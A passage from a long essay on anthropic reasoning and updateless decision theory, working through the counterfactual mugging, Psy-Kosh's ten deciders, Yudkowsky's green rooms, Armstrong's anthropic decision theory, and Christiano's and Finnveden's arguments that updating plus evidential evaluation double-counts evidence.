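This is the bottom of the fraction in NBDT's version of Bayes' rule. It is the same for every world, so you can take it outside the sum that gives NBDT's score:

NBDT(π) = PBDT(π) / D(π)

If D(π) is the same positive number for every policy, NBDT divides all of PBDT's scores by that number, which doesn't change their order, so the two theories recommend the same policy. This always happens when your choice has no effect on whether you exist, as in the mugging.

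It also happens with the button. Your policy affects which worlds contain you with the button, but under either policy they consist of one world with a probability of 0.495 and one with a probability of 0.005. D is therefore 0.5 for both. PBDT's scores are half of NBDT's:

PBDT(press) = 0.495 × 999 + 0.005 × (−1) = 494.5

PBDT(don't press) = 0.005 × 1,000 + 0.495 × 0 = 5

PBDT also recommends pressing, but for a slightly different reason. Your choice affects whether you hold the button in a world where humanity survived or in one where it died out. PBDT considers only the world where you hold the button, so it favors the choice that has you holding it in the world where humanity survived. This reasoning doesn't imply that pressing makes survival more likely.

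Fallenstein found this failure a compelling argument against PBDT, but had another objection, which depends on how we interpret the zeros. If they express what you really want, you should press the button, and SUDT would agree once its utility function included those preferences. Fallenstein said in the discussion of *SUDT* that your values are part of the problem and that a decision theory doesn't have to correct them. But these would be very odd values. If Omega hadn't given you the button, you would still have woken up in 2100 with the same friends and memories. To have PBDT's preferences, you would have to not care at all about a version of yourself who was exactly like you until five seconds ago. Fallenstein also imagined being an l-zombie who could influence the real world, and concluded that being one wouldn't be a reason to stop caring about that world.

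Alternatively, the zeros might just be a mathematical way to carry out updating. Then it is unclear where they come from, because ordinary Bayesian updating doesn't use the utility of worlds you aren't in. As with the umbrella, adding the same amount to every utility shouldn't change what you do, because it doesn't change what you want. With PBDT it can, because the worlds without you stay at zero while the utilities of the other worlds change.

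To see this, suppose humanity had only a 10% chance of surviving. Pressers now get the button with probability 0.1 × 0.99 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.108, and non-pressers get it with probability 0.892. PBDT gives pressing a score of 98.9 and not pressing a score of 1, so it still recommends pressing. Now add 200 to every utility, so that extinction has utility 200 and survival has utility 1,200. The score for pressing rises by 0.108 × 200 to 120.5, and the score for not pressing rises by 0.892 × 200 to 179.4. PBDT no longer recommends pressing, although your preferences haven't changed. NBDT doesn't have this defect, because it divides by D, so adding 200 to every utility adds 200 to both of its scores. But NBDT recommends pressing in both cases.

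Fallenstein's own example is simpler. Omega creates you if and only if it predicts that you will press a certain button. Under PBDT, you should press if the world with you in it has a utility above zero and not press if it is below. But ordinary decision theory doesn't determine where zero should be.

Fallenstein knew of no way to update that did better than NBDT, PBDT or the ad hoc repair, and concluded that trying to update in general was hopeless. SUDT could replace updating, since the two agree in ordinary problems. This was the second reason for the change of mind. The button case is strong evidence against NBDT and PBDT but a weaker reason to pay the mugger. It supports paying only if you assume that a single rule must cover both cases and that no better rule for updating will turn up. An updater can reject NBDT and still keep the $100, because the mugging leaves no doubt about which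 worlds to exclude.

### Caring less about worlds without you

Wei Dai suggested a compromise in which you might care somewhat less about worlds without you than about your own, though he could see why someone would reject complete indifference to them. In his example, he changed the amounts in the mugging so that Omega asks for $100 on tails and would have given you $101 on heads. A fully updateless agent still pays, because paying gains 0.5 × $101 − 0.5 × $100 = 50 cents on average, but someone who cares a little less about the heads world refuses.

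Let w be how much you care about a dollar in a world where Omega doesn't ask you, compared with a dollar in your own. You pay if 101w is more than 100, so caring 1% less is enough to make you refuse. In Nesov's version you pay if 10,000w is more than 100, so caring a little over 1% as much is enough to make you pay. This fits how many people feel about bargains with Omega, since they might give up $100 for a huge benefit in a world that could have been, but not for a benefit worth barely more than $100.

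Dai considered this because updateless agents can't be selfish in the way people are, as he explained in the discussion of *SUDT*. If you copy an updateless agent, both copies will agree on how much the first copy matters relative to the second, whereas each copy of a typical selfish person will care more about itself. The same sort of selfishness seems to underlie the intuition that you should say H, so Dai wasn't sure that updateless decision theory handled the mugging correctly. He didn't think we could settle the matter until we understood whether selfishness was a mistake.

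One commenter doubted that such selfishness could last in an agent able to rewrite itself. One reply was that the agent might value being selfish, or value the existence of selfish agents. Someone then objected that the agent, before it is copied, will want both copies to care about whatever it cares about. A commenter on *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* raised a similar worry. If agents rewrite themselves to stop updating, nearly all agents that will ever exist may have stopped long ago, and it would be odd if updating were correct but hardly anyone did it. The commenter suggested that updating might be right only for agents whose values refer to themselves in particular, and that we may happen to be among the few such agents.

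Caring less about worlds in which you don't hold the button doesn't help much. If you multiply the utility of those worlds by w and add the result to PBDT's scores, pressing scores 494.5 + 5w, because the prior probability that humanity survives and a presser gets no button is only 0.005. Not pressing scores 5 + 495w. If you care 90% as much about worlds in which you don't hold the button, pressing scores 499 and not pressing scores 450.5, so you press. You stop pressing only when w is above about 0.999. So a weight low enough to give you a noticeable reason to refuse the $101 mugging still makes you press.

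Dai also suggested dividing your utility function into two parts. The part about other people would be updateless, and the part about yourself would update on what you observe. This works better, because humanity's survival matters mainly for the sake of other people. Humanity's survival therefore contributes 500 to the score of either policy, and the only difference is your own small loss, so you don't press. The same division would let you keep your $100 in Nesov's mugging, where only your own money is at stake, and say T in the biased-coin version, where everyone's life is at stake.

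But you might also have a selfish preference about what happened to humanity, because if it died out, you will spend the rest of your life as one of the last few people on Earth. Suppose that living in a flourishing world is worth 10 to you. If the selfish part of your utility function updates on having the button and you evaluate acts evidentially, pressing has an expected utility of 0.99 × 10 − 1 = 8.9 for that part, and not pressing has 0.01 × 10 = 0.1. Both acts have the same expected utility for the unselfish part, so you press after all, this time for selfish reasons.

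## Many people in separate rooms, one shared choice

The third assumption of the agreement result, that each world contains one decision by one person, can fail without a predictor, in a case with only a coin and ten people in separate rooms.

### Ten people and a donation

The problem comes from a commenter called Psy-Kosh, and *Solve Psy-Kosh's non-anthropic problem* restates it in simple terms. You are one of ten people who all want a certain charity to get as much money as possible. An organizer puts each of you in a separate room, tosses a fair coin, and picks deciders at random, one on heads or nine on tails. You learn whether you are a decider, but not how many others there are. Each decider then says "yea" or "nay". If all the deciders say "yea", the charity gets $1,000 on tails but only $100 on heads. If they all say "nay", it gets $700 either way. If they disagree, it gets nothing.

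Suppose the ten of you can discuss this beforehand. A plan to say "yea" raises 0.5 × $1,000 + 0.5 × $100 = $550 on average, and a plan to say "nay" raises $700 for certain, so you agree on "nay".

Then you learn that you are a decider. This had a 90% chance on tails and a 10% chance on heads, so Bayes' rule raises the probability of tails from 0.5 to 0.9. If the other deciders reason as you do, "yea" now seems to be worth 0.9 × $1,000 + 0.1 × $100 = $910. You and every other decider therefore say "yea" whichever way the coin landed, and the charity gets $550 on average.

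It isn't enough to reply that "nay" was the better plan. The post asks readers to find the mistake in the second calculation too.

The 90% is correct, so the mistake lies elsewhere. In twenty typical rounds, the coin lands heads ten times, with 10 deciders in total, and tails ten times, with 90. A decider who believes the coin landed tails is therefore right 90 times out of 100. In every round, nine people draw the right conclusion about the coin and one draws the wrong one. The person who is wrong is the only non-decider when the coin lands tails, but the only decider when it lands heads. As a commenter pointed out, this means that half the time the decision rests with the one person misled by the evidence. Over the twenty rounds, saying "yea" raises $11,000 and saying "nay" raises $14,000.

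It also helps to look at what each plan is worth when you aren't a decider:

| What you have learned | Chance of tails | Average if deciders say "yea" | Average if deciders say "nay" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.5 | $550 | $700 |
| You are a decider | 0.9 | $910 | $700 |
| You are not a decider | 0.1 | $190 | $700 |

Saying "yea" looks $210 better when you are a decider, but it is $510 worse when you aren't, and the two cases are equally likely. You want the charity to have the money in both. If your reasoning as a decider would lead you to say "yea", whoever decides in your place will probably reason the same way.

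### Nine people, one donation

To see where the $910 comes from, add up the deciders' posterior expected utilities, weighted by prior probability, as in the agreement proof. Each of the ten people has a 0.5 chance of being a decider, so the total for "yea" is 10 × 0.5 × $910 = $4,550, and the total for "nay" is 10 × 0.5 × $700 = $3,500. These totals count every donation on tails nine times, once for each decider, and every donation on heads once:

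$4,550 = 0.5 × 9 × $1,000 + 0.5 × 1 × $100

This way of counting would be right if the organizer made a separate donation for each decider, but the nine deciders together produce only one. With separate donations, "yea" would also be the better plan beforehand, and updating would do no harm.

Several commenters proposed dividing the credit, so that each of the nine deciders counts a ninth of the donation on tails and the sole decider counts all of it on heads. "Yea" is then worth 0.9 × $1,000/9 + 0.1 × $100 = $110, and "nay" is worth 0.9 × $700/9 + 0.1 × $700 = $140, which restores the ratio of $550 to $700. Nick Bostrom had suggested the same division for an earlier problem of this kind. The division gives the right answer, but it is hard to see why each of the nine is responsible for only a ninth of the donation when any one of them could lose the charity the whole $1,000 by saying "nay".

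*Anthropical Paradoxes are Paradoxes of Probability Theory* suggests using two probabilities for tails. You learn something when you find out that you are a decider, because you might not have been one, but you already knew that there would be a decider. The donation depends on what the deciders do, whoever they are, so the joint choice should use the original 50%. For private bets, you should still use 90%. If the organizer also let you bet $10 at even odds on how the coin landed, you should bet on tails, with an expected gain of $8, and still say "nay".

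This is good advice, and it also follows from SUDT. Only your own guess affects your private winnings, so the agreement result applies to that bet. But it is doubtful that using two probabilities defends updating, because someone who knows they are a decider but ignores this when choosing for the group is doing what an updateless agent does.

Another commenter treated the case as a coordination problem. If you have arranged to meet a friend at a pizzeria and notice a better one two blocks away, you still go to the worse one because you would rather eat together. But the deciders already coordinate. They all get the same news and switch to "yea", and the charity loses money as a result.

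The $910 depends on the deciders agreeing, but they don't have to be sure that they will. Let r be the chance that the other eight deciders, if there are any, all give the same answer as you, whichever answer you give. "Yea" is worth 10 + 900r dollars and "nay" is worth 70 + 630r, so an evidential updater says "yea" whenever r is above about 0.22. A causal updater who expects the others to say "nay" will also say "nay". This reply becomes more important with forgetful agents.

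### A million people and a biased coin

Fallenstein's *SUDT* describes a case with higher stakes and much stronger evidence, in which Omega doesn't need to predict anything. Omega puts you and 999,999 other people in separate rooms and tosses a coin that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of landing heads. On heads, it asks all of you to say H or T, and builds a friendly AI if everyone says H. On tails, it asks one randomly chosen person, and builds the friendly AI if that person says T. In both cases, it destroys the world if it doesn't build the AI.

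Suppose Omega asks you. The prior probability that the coin lands heads and Omega asks you is 0.001, and the corresponding probability for tails is 0.999 × 1/1,000,000, or about one in a million. So the odds are about 1,000 to 1 in favor of heads. If everyone else will answer as you do, H seems to give humanity a 99.9% chance of survival.

But if everyone follows this reasoning, humanity survives only when the coin lands heads, which happens once in a thousand tries. If everyone says T, humanity survives the other 999 times. Imagine a thousand groups of a million people, each on its own planet with its own coin, and only one coin lands heads. Omega asks all million people in the heads group and one person in each of the others. Of the 1,000,999 people it asks, a million correctly believe that their coin landed heads, but if everyone asked acts on that belief and says H, the people on the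 other 999 planets die.

The group's chance of success depends on how many people reason alike. If n people would say T and the rest would say H, the group always fails on heads, and on tails it succeeds with probability n/1,000,000. A group that had settled on H would therefore do better only if at least 1,002 people switched. Fallenstein assumes that everyone uses the same decision theory, so either they will all switch or none will.

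Fallenstein calls this the "probably counterfactual mugging". In Nesov's mugging, you pay because of a result that you know didn't happen. Here you say T because of what happens if the coin landed tails, and that is still possible but very unlikely. Tails could have happened in a million ways, one for each person Omega might have picked, and you have ruled out all but one. Nearly all the benefit of saying T comes from the ways you have ruled out.

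Fallenstein defends T with the l-zombie argument. If Omega asked someone else, the version of you that hears the question doesn't exist, but the person Omega did ask reasons as you would and gives the same answer.

The argument is more convincing here than it was for the old coin. On tails, a real person hears the question and wrongly concludes that the coin landed heads, so nobody can object that there is no one to be mistaken. You are in a room in the tails worlds too, and you will die if that person says H. An updater can still say that Omega has in fact asked you, so those worlds aren't the actual one. But they can't say that only a hypothetical person would suffer from the policy, because on tails it kills a million people in the rooms.

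### Green rooms and red rooms

Psy-Kosh was responding to a 2009 problem by Eliezer Yudkowsky in which the people in the rooms are all copies of you. Yudkowsky used the 256th binary digit of pi, which you don't know, instead of a coin. If the digit is 1 (heads), he creates 18 copies of you in green rooms and 2 in red rooms. If it is 0 (tails), he creates 2 in green rooms and 18 in red. You wake up in a green room. One natural conclusion is that heads now has a probability of 90%.

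Yudkowsky then asks every copy in a green room the same question. If they all say yes, each copy in a green room gets $1 and each copy in a red room loses $3. You care equally about all the copies, so saying yes gains 18 × $1 − 2 × $3 = $12 on heads and loses 18 × $3 − 2 × $1 = $52 on tails.

Before waking up: 0.5 × $12 − 0.5 × $52 = −$20

In a green room: 0.9 × $12 − 0.1 × $52 = +$5.60

So you want your copies to say no, but each copy that wakes up in a green room wants to say yes. Yudkowsky took this as an argument that an agent would rewrite itself to stop updating on anthropic evidence, meaning evidence about its own existence or its place among other observers.

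He had first suspected that the calculation counted the winnings of the copies in green rooms twice. To check, he tried a version in which you care only about the number of paperclips in the world. If all the copies in green rooms say yes, he makes one paperclip on heads and destroys three on tails. The expected gain is −1 paperclip beforehand and 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 3 = +0.6 in a green room, so the conflict remains and doesn't depend on counting who benefits. But the calculation still counts each outcome once for every copy that says yes, the mistake that turns $550 into $910.

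Yudkowsky was also unhappy with the alternative. If you can't learn anything from having orderly experiences, you may have to conclude that you are a Boltzmann brain, a brain that random motion has thrown together with false memories. This is close to Fallenstein's worry about being an l-zombie.

Psy-Kosh's reply, *Actually... how is this an anthropic situation AT ALL?*, removed the copies. Twenty people each draw a marble from a bucket without looking. A coin flip decided whether the bucket holds 18 green marbles and 2 red ones or the reverse. Everyone who draws green has to say yes or no. The payoffs and all the other numbers are the same as before, but the evidence is now the color of a marble. If the green rooms are a reason not to update on your own existence, they are also a reason not to update on the color of a marble. Yudkowsky thought this was an extremely good point, and agreed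 that someone who draws a green marble should be 90% sure that the bucket is mostly green.

The conflict therefore doesn't depend on strange theories about who you might be. Copies do simplify the problem, though, because different people might give different answers, which identical copies in identical rooms can't easily do. When Fallenstein replaces the million people with a million copies, SUDT needs only two worlds and one choice, and the problem becomes formally the same as the biased-coin mugging.

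### Deciding without a probability

When a case involves copies, people also disagree about what to believe. Suppose a machine tosses a fair coin and creates one person on heads, or two identical people in separate rooms on tails. You wake up in one of the rooms. The self-sampling assumption leaves the chance of tails at 1/2 if we compare you only with people the machine might create. The self-indication assumption raises it to 2/3, because there are twice as many people in your situation on tails.

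Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, proposes a way to decide what to do without settling the probability. He argues that a probability wouldn't be enough, because you would also need to know whether to take account of the other person's matching choice and how much you care about what happens to them.

His test is a coupon that pays £1 on tails. Everyone the machine creates can buy one at a price of £x, and since they are identical, they all make the same choice. If they share a cause that will receive all their money, it loses x on heads and gains 2(1 − x) on tails. On average, the cause gains

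0.5 × (−x) + 0.5 × 2(1 − x) = 1 − 1.5x

so they should buy at any price below £2/3. If they care instead about the average gain per person, the two gains on tails count as one. The result is then 0.5 − x, and they should pay no more than £1/2.

Selfish people are a harder case, because selfishness can mean two things. Call the two people the machine might create A and B. On heads, it creates one of them at random. If A cares only about A's own body, a world containing only B is worth nothing to A. If A cares about psychological continuity, A cares about whichever person exists on heads, since that person has an identical mind, but still cares only about A on tails.

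| What you care about | Heads, only A exists (0.25) | Heads, only B exists (0.25) | Tails, both exist (0.5) | Highest price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A shared cause, or everyone's total gain | −x | −x | 2(1 − x) | £2/3 |
| The average gain | −x | −x | 1 − x | £1/2 |
| Yourself, by body | −x | 0 | 1 − x | £2/3 |
| Yourself, by mind | −x | −x | 1 − x | £1/2 |

All these prices use the same ordinary probabilities for the coin. The buyers differ only in what they want.

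Armstrong justifies these answers with three principles. First, you can commit to a later decision, provided your later self remembers the commitment and wants the same things. Second, two problems with the same people, choices, consequences and probabilities should get the same answer, however they came about. The machine's creations should therefore decide as they would if they had all come from one earlier person who could have made a commitment. Third, two problems should get the same answer if the same combinations of choices are possible and each combination is worth the same to everyone. He needs the third principle only for selfish people, and he admits that someone who evaluates acts causally might reject it.

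The second principle matters most for the mugging. Under this principle, it is irrelevant whether you ever had an earlier self who didn't know how the coin would land. Anyone convinced by Fallenstein's 2010 argument for refusing under a blue sky therefore has a reason to reject the principle.

For people who aren't identical, such as Psy-Kosh's ten, Armstrong relies on what he calls self-confirming linkings. A linking is a limit on which combinations of choices can occur, and it is self-confirming if it comes true whenever everyone believes it. In a symmetric game, "we will both choose the same" is self-confirming. "We will choose differently" isn't, because two people who believed it would reason from it identically and make the same choice. Under anthropic decision theory, you accept a self-confirming linking with anyone who would do the same, then maximize expected utility using the ordinary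 probabilities. If the ten people accept that all deciders will answer alike, they compare $550 for "yea" with $700 for "nay" and say "nay".

Armstrong claims only that people who follow this decision theory can make gains that others miss, not that it is the ideal theory. It is also incomplete, since people with different interests still need a way to agree on how to divide those gains.

Selfishness can create a conflict by itself. A commenter on Psy-Kosh's problem turned the mugging into a game for two people who don't care about each other. A coin flip picks one of them, and the organizer asks that person for $100. If that person pays, the other gets $10,000. Beforehand, both would agree to pay if picked, because the agreement is worth $4,950 to each of them on average. But once the coin has picked you, paying only helps a stranger. If you cared about the stranger's money as much as your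 own, you would pay even after updating. In Psy-Kosh's problem, everyone wants the same thing and the conflict is still there, so the selfishness that Wei Dai saw behind the intuition for H can't explain it.

Armstrong also applies his theory to Bostrom's presumptuous philosopher. In this case, physics leaves two possible universes equally likely, but one has a trillion trillion times as many observers and copies of the philosopher as the other. Under the self-indication assumption, he is almost certain that he lives in the larger universe, and will bet on it at a trillion trillion to one, even against strong experimental evidence. Armstrong thinks this bet makes sense if the philosopher wants to maximize everyone's total gains, because if he is right, a trillion trillion copies of him win too. Armstrong says a selfish philosopher should bet at even odds. By Armstrong's own coupon prices,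 though, this is true only if the philosopher is selfish by mind. If he cares only about his own body, he should still favor the larger universe, because he is far more likely to have existed there.

It would be odd to treat these betting odds as beliefs, since you would then become more confident in the larger universe just by becoming more generous. DiGiovanni makes a similar complaint in *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*, where he argues that people who choose their updating rule by how well it makes them bet would have to change their beliefs about the world with their decision theory and their altruism. He would rather choose beliefs on their own merits. Armstrong avoids the complaint by not assigning self-locating probabilities at all, but Psy-Kosh's ten rooms don't require that. A decider there can be 90% sure of tails, and should be willing to stake up to $9 to win $1 on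 it in a private bet, however generous they are.

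## A bet on an unreliable calculator

In Psy-Kosh's rooms, nine deciders could each take full credit for a single donation. In a case that the AI researcher Paul Christiano published in 2021, everyone makes their own bet with a separate payoff, but people who combine updating with evidential evaluation still lose heavily. The evidence is a calculator reading. Nobody's existence depends on it, and the number of people is the same whatever the truth is.

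### Four ways to score one bet

In *EDT with updating double counts*, someone offers you a bet on a mathematical statement X. Christiano's example is that 139926 is a quadratic residue modulo 314159, meaning that some square number leaves a remainder of 139926 when divided by 314159. You can't work this out yourself, so you give X a probability of 50%. But you have a calculator that makes random errors 1% of the time, and it displays "true". The bet pays $1 if X is true and loses $1,000 if X is false.

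Bayes' rule raises the probability of X to 99%, which is far too low to justify risking $1,000 to win $1. The bet's expected value is 0.99 × $1 − 0.01 × $1,000 = −$9.01. At that probability, risking more than $99 to win $1 would lose money on average.

Christiano then assumes that the universe is so large that many copies of you face this same choice, which he finds plausible mainly because of the many-worlds interpretation. He also assumes that you care about the copies' total winnings, regardless of who wins them, and that copies with the same reading make the same choice. X is either true for every copy or false for every copy, but the calculators' errors are random, so some copies get a different reading from yours.

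Suppose there are N copies. If X is true, 0.99N of them see "true", and if they bet, they win $0.99N altogether. If X is false, only 0.01N of them see "true", and betting loses them $1,000 × 0.01N = $10N. An evidential updater weights these totals by the posterior:

0.99 × $0.99N − 0.01 × $10N = +$0.88N

So the updater bets. Someone who uses the prior declines:

0.5 × $0.99N − 0.5 × $10N = −$4.5N

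You can combine either probability with either way of counting the winnings:

| Probability of X | Winnings you count | Value of betting | Most you would risk to win $1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Your own | −$499.50 | $1 |
| 99% | Your own | −$9.01 | $99 |
| 50% | All the copies' | −$4.5N | $99 |
| 99% | All the copies' | +$0.88N | $9,801 |

The top row leaves out the reading. The bottom row uses it twice, once because the reading makes X 99 times as likely as its opposite, and again because 99 times as many copies bet if X is true. Multiplying 99 by 99 gives 9,801. The two middle rows each use the reading once and give the right odds.

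To see that the updater's odds are wrong, suppose a hundred copies consider 200 such statements, half of them true. For each true statement, 99 copies see "true" and bet, and across all 100 true statements these bets win $9,900. For each false statement, one copy sees "true" and loses $1,000, for a total of $100,000. The copies lose $90,100 overall, even though 9,900 of their 10,000 bets were on true statements, as the 99% posterior implies.

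The agreement proof shows why using the evidence once is enough. Each copy has a 0.5 chance of seeing "true", and betting then costs that copy $9.01 on average. Summed over N copies, this gives the same −$4.5N as calculating with the prior. The proof justifies weighting the posterior value of your own bet by the chance that you face it, but not using the posterior to value everyone's bets together.

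A causal updater counts only their own bet, so they decline. But one commenter on Christiano's post pointed out that the problem also arises outside evidential evaluation. Functional decision theory treats your decision as fixing what every copy of your reasoning does. If you update first and then apply it, you count the same 0.99N winners and make the same bet.

Another commenter thought that a program could learn the same habit through reinforcement learning, in which it learns to repeat whatever earned it a reward. Suppose many copies of a program each receive the group's total winnings as their reward. In each round, only the copies with one randomly chosen reading can bet. When that reading is correct, 99% of the copies bet, and they all learn that betting pays. When it is wrong, the group loses far more money, but only 1% of the copies bet and learn from the loss. The copies therefore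 learn to bet, even though betting loses the group money on average.

### Updating as a description

Christiano thinks an evidential reasoner can't give up the second use of the evidence. If you care about all the copies and your choice tells you what they will do, you have to add up their results, so worlds with more copies count for more. So he gives up the first use. He sees an excellent, simple argument for choosing evidentially, but no good argument for updating your beliefs first.

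He admits that this sounds wild, but he replies that the usual arguments for updating are about how to bet. Some rest on counting the observers in each possible world who would see what you see, and others show that someone who doesn't update will accept a set of bets that is sure to lose. These arguments support accepting certain odds, and you already accept those odds if you add up the copies' winnings using the prior. In the calculator case, you will risk up to $99 to win $1, exactly as if you were 99% sure. On this view, updating describes what happens in the calculation, and the 99% is its result. An evidential reasoner can likewise treat causation as a useful description of good decision-making rather than a part of it.

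*Lukas Finnveden's Shortform*, a 2026 thread, explains how you should use evidence without excluding the worlds that conflict with it. When you see a blue sky, you still count the worlds where it is some other color, and you use the prior to judge how well things would go if people like you who see a blue sky did one thing or another. You learn from the observation whose choices yours is linked to.

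This should make an evidential reasoner pay in the counterfactual mugging, because people who pay on tails average $4,950 under the prior. Christiano thinks someone who still refuses has different values, though he is less confident about this part of his argument. He imagines splitting into two copies, A and B, who will live in separate worlds. If A presses a button, A loses $1 and B gains $2. If B presses, nothing happens. While neither copy knows which one it is, both want to press. Once A has seen the letter "A", it presses only if it cares about B. Unlike an ordinary selfish person, an updateless agent cares about the copies who saw something else.

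This explains why you might want to become updateless. Any two people could gain by promising to value each other's welfare, and two copies who haven't yet seen their letters are unusually well placed to make that deal. The same explanation fits the mugging less well, because B exists and the person who would have received $10,000 doesn't. Christiano suspects that the word "exist" causes the confusion in such cases, and asks in what sense someone can fail to exist if they get money because of your choice. But in the mugging, the coin landed tails and nobody got any money, and an updater who points this out doesn't seem confused about the word.

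### When a proof takes the place of a reading

Finnveden added an example in which the evidence is a proof. Two mathematical statements, Y1 and Y2, each have an independent 50% chance of being true, and X is the claim that both are true. Half of your copies try to prove Y1 and the other half try to prove Y2. Any copy that tries to prove a true statement succeeds, and no copy has time to try both.

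You prove Y1, so X now has a 50% probability, and you should risk no more than $1 to win $1. But suppose you think your choice is linked to the choices of all the copies who prove something. If X is true, they all have a proof, so they all bet and win. If X is false, then Y2 is false, and only the half who proved Y1 bet and lose. Twice as many copies bet when X is true, so an evidential updater will risk up to $2 to win $1.

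By the prior, there is a 1/4 chance that both statements are true and every copy wins $1, and a 1/2 chance that exactly one is true and half the copies lose $2. The average is

1/4 × $1 − 1/2 × 1/2 × $2 = −$0.25 per copy.

Finnveden also found a pair of bets that this reasoner accepts, one before the proof and one after, which together lose money whenever a proof turns up. The pair is nearly the same as an earlier Dutch book by Vincent Conitzer.

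Another commenter noted that it makes no difference whether the evidence is mathematical or physical. You could replace the two statements with claims about cosmology and the proofs with decisive experiments. The result depends on which people you think your choice is linked to. If it is linked only to those who proved Y1, the same number of people bet whether X is true or false, and you risk no more than $1. So this example needs a stronger assumption than the calculator example, because you have to see yourself as making the same choice as people who know something different.

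If Finnveden is right, though, evidential reasoners can't safely revise the beliefs they use to make decisions, even when they have a proof. He finds this awkward because nobody starts out with a complete and consistent prior. People have to reason their way to one, and he doesn't know how to allow that reasoning without also allowing the kind that double-counts. One reply was that the beliefs you need in order to reason at all can't cause double-counting. Your counterpart who proved Y2 reasons as you do without knowing Y1, so Y1 isn't one of those beliefs. Finnveden thinks this reply works only if all the agents with linked choices start from the same basic beliefs, and he suspects they could start from different ones and still be linked closely enough to double-count.

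### Nesov's calculator

Nesov had already used a thought experiment about an unreliable calculator to ask how knowledge from observation differs from knowledge from reasoning. You are taking a test that asks whether Q is even, where Q is a number given by a formula too complicated for you to evaluate. Your calculator, which is 99% reliable, displays "even", so you write "even". Omega then asks you to consider what would have happened if the calculator had displayed "odd" for the same formula. You decide what Omega will write on the test sheet in that case.

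The updateless answer for the other sheet is "odd". By the prior, Q is odd 99 times out of 100 when the calculator displays "odd". A policy of writing whatever the calculator displays is therefore right 99% of the time, while a policy of writing "even" on both sheets is right only half the time. The more obvious answer is "even", because the formula is the same in both cases, so Q has the same value in both, and you are 99% sure that it is even.

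One commenter disagreed, and argued with Nesov about how Omega picks the people it visits. Suppose Omega visits someone at random, whatever their calculator displays, and offers to copy their answer onto the sheets of everyone who got the other reading. That person's reading is right 99% of the time. If everyone accepts such offers, the sheets are all right 99% of the time and all wrong the other 1%. If everyone declines, 99% of the sheets are right every time, which is the same average. But Nesov's Omega appears only when the calculator displays "even", so accepting its offer would put "even" on the other sheets whether Q is even or odd.

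In both calculator cases, you can rely on the reading when you fill in your own sheet or make your own bet. The mistake is using the updated probability for a choice that affects other people, who saw "odd" in Nesov's case or who also saw "true" in Christiano's. Nesov also asked how similar knowledge from reasoning is to knowledge from observation. Finnveden's two statements suggest that it can be very similar if other people might have proved something else.

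### A $10 ticket that looks worth $91

Finnveden's other example is a lottery in which a $10 ticket has a 1% chance of winning $100. You care only about how much money a certain charity gets, and if you keep the $10, you can donate it. You can cheaply make up to 1,000 copies of yourself, in any state of mind you like.

Suppose you adopt the policy of buying the ticket and, if it wins, making 1,000 copies who are in exactly your present situation. There will be 1,001 people in your situation if the ticket wins and only one if it loses. The self-indication assumption weights each outcome by this number, so the probability of winning becomes

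(1,001 × 0.01) / (1,001 × 0.01 + 1 × 0.99) = 10.01/11 = 0.91.

Buying the ticket now seems to be worth $91 to the charity, though the ticket will bring in only $1 on average. The case resembles that of Adam and the wounded deer, except that Adam's reasoning relied on the self-sampling assumption. In a follow-up comment, Finnveden credits Vivek Hebbar with combining this idea with a Dutch book to make a similar scheme work under self-sampling.

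The $91 depends on both updating and evidential evaluation, as the calculator bet does. A commenter in the 2026 thread blamed evidential evaluation alone, because it means choosing whatever would be the best news. But if an evidential reasoner keeps the prior, they value the ticket at $1 and donate the $10, and someone who updates but evaluates causally won't expect making copies to help the ticket win.

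The lottery is the more absurd of the two, but it threatens ordinary updating less because it involves evidence about how many people like you there are. You could reject the self-indication assumption and still trust calculators.

### Two updates or one?

A commenter on Christiano's post argued that the evidential updater is right to take the calculator bet, because the number of copies who bet is a real effect of your choice and so should count. The commenter compared Christiano's bet with one in which every copy bets on whatever its own calculator displays. In that version, 0.99N copies win $1 and 0.01N copies lose $1,000 whether X is true or false, so the total is −$9.01N. In Christiano's version, only the copies who see "true" bet, so nobody loses if X is true.

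That is an advantage, but if X is false, nobody wins. Letting only these copies bet raises the total by $10N if X is true and lowers it by $0.99N if X is false. If you weight the two cases equally, betting still loses $4.5N on average. It comes out ahead only if you give the case where X is true 99 times the weight, which is the step that Christiano rejects.

A commenter in the 2026 thread defended the bet with an analogy in which a 99% reliable calculator shows "true" for a statement X. If the calculator is correct, there is a 99% chance that someone clones you N times, and if it is wrong, there is a 1% chance. The commenter concludes that you should accept odds of 9,999 to 1, a rounded figure. When you see "true", you learn that X is probably true and that you probably have many clones. The commenter thinks the calculator bet involves the same two updates, and that it looks like a mistake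 only because both updates use the number 0.99.

The reply was that the best policy differs between the two cases. In 10,000 runs of the analogy, the reading is correct 9,900 times, and someone clones you in 9,801 of those runs. The reading is wrong in the other 100 runs, and someone clones you in one of them. The clones therefore bet in 9,801 winning runs for every losing one, so you would commit in advance to odds of 9,801 to 1. In Christiano's case, all N copies exist from the start, and whenever X is false, one in a hundred of them sees "true" and loses the bet. There you would commit to odds of only 99 to 1. The analogy shows that two updates are sometimes right, but they are right there because wrong readings with many clones are extremely rare, which isn't true in Christiano's case.

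Someone else in the thread thought that evidential updaters would decline the bet after all, because their choices are linked to many more people than Christiano allows for. Across a large universe, people like you are betting on many different statements, and you have no evidence about most of them. Suppose your choice is linked to the choices of just one other group of N copies, who are considering a different statement. If the members of that group who see "true" also bet, you expect them to lose $4.5N, far more than the $0.88N you expect your own group to gain.

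Finnveden thought this might be right but found it unsatisfying. You would be declining only because of bets elsewhere, and you might still double-count if a decision had high enough stakes and came up widely enough throughout the universe. He regards the updater's bets as "accounting errors", which a sound rule should avoid even if the universe contains nothing else. Another participant replied that nobody has directly experienced the effects of many copies of themselves acting at once, so we shouldn't trust our intuitions about Christiano's case. But a hundred colleagues who reason alike, own similar calculators and pay their winnings into a joint account would lose money in the same way, so the calculation doesn't depend on copies.

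### Beliefs for their own sake

DiGiovanni's *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* is the most thorough defense of this way of choosing. He considers the calculator case and sees no error in using the evidence twice. Your observations are evidence about which world you are in, and your choice is evidence about what other people in that world will do. He sees no reason in principle to ignore either.

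He thinks critics of double counting rely on a view he calls pragmatism. On this view, you should hold a belief only if it guides your actions and those actions meet some standard of good decision-making, such as not accepting bets that are sure to lose. To test this, he asks whether you would give up beliefs altogether if you had only one decision to make in your whole life, so that nobody could exploit you with a series of bets. He also objects that Christiano lets principles such as simplicity help decide which prior to have, but doesn't let similar principles decide how to revise it.

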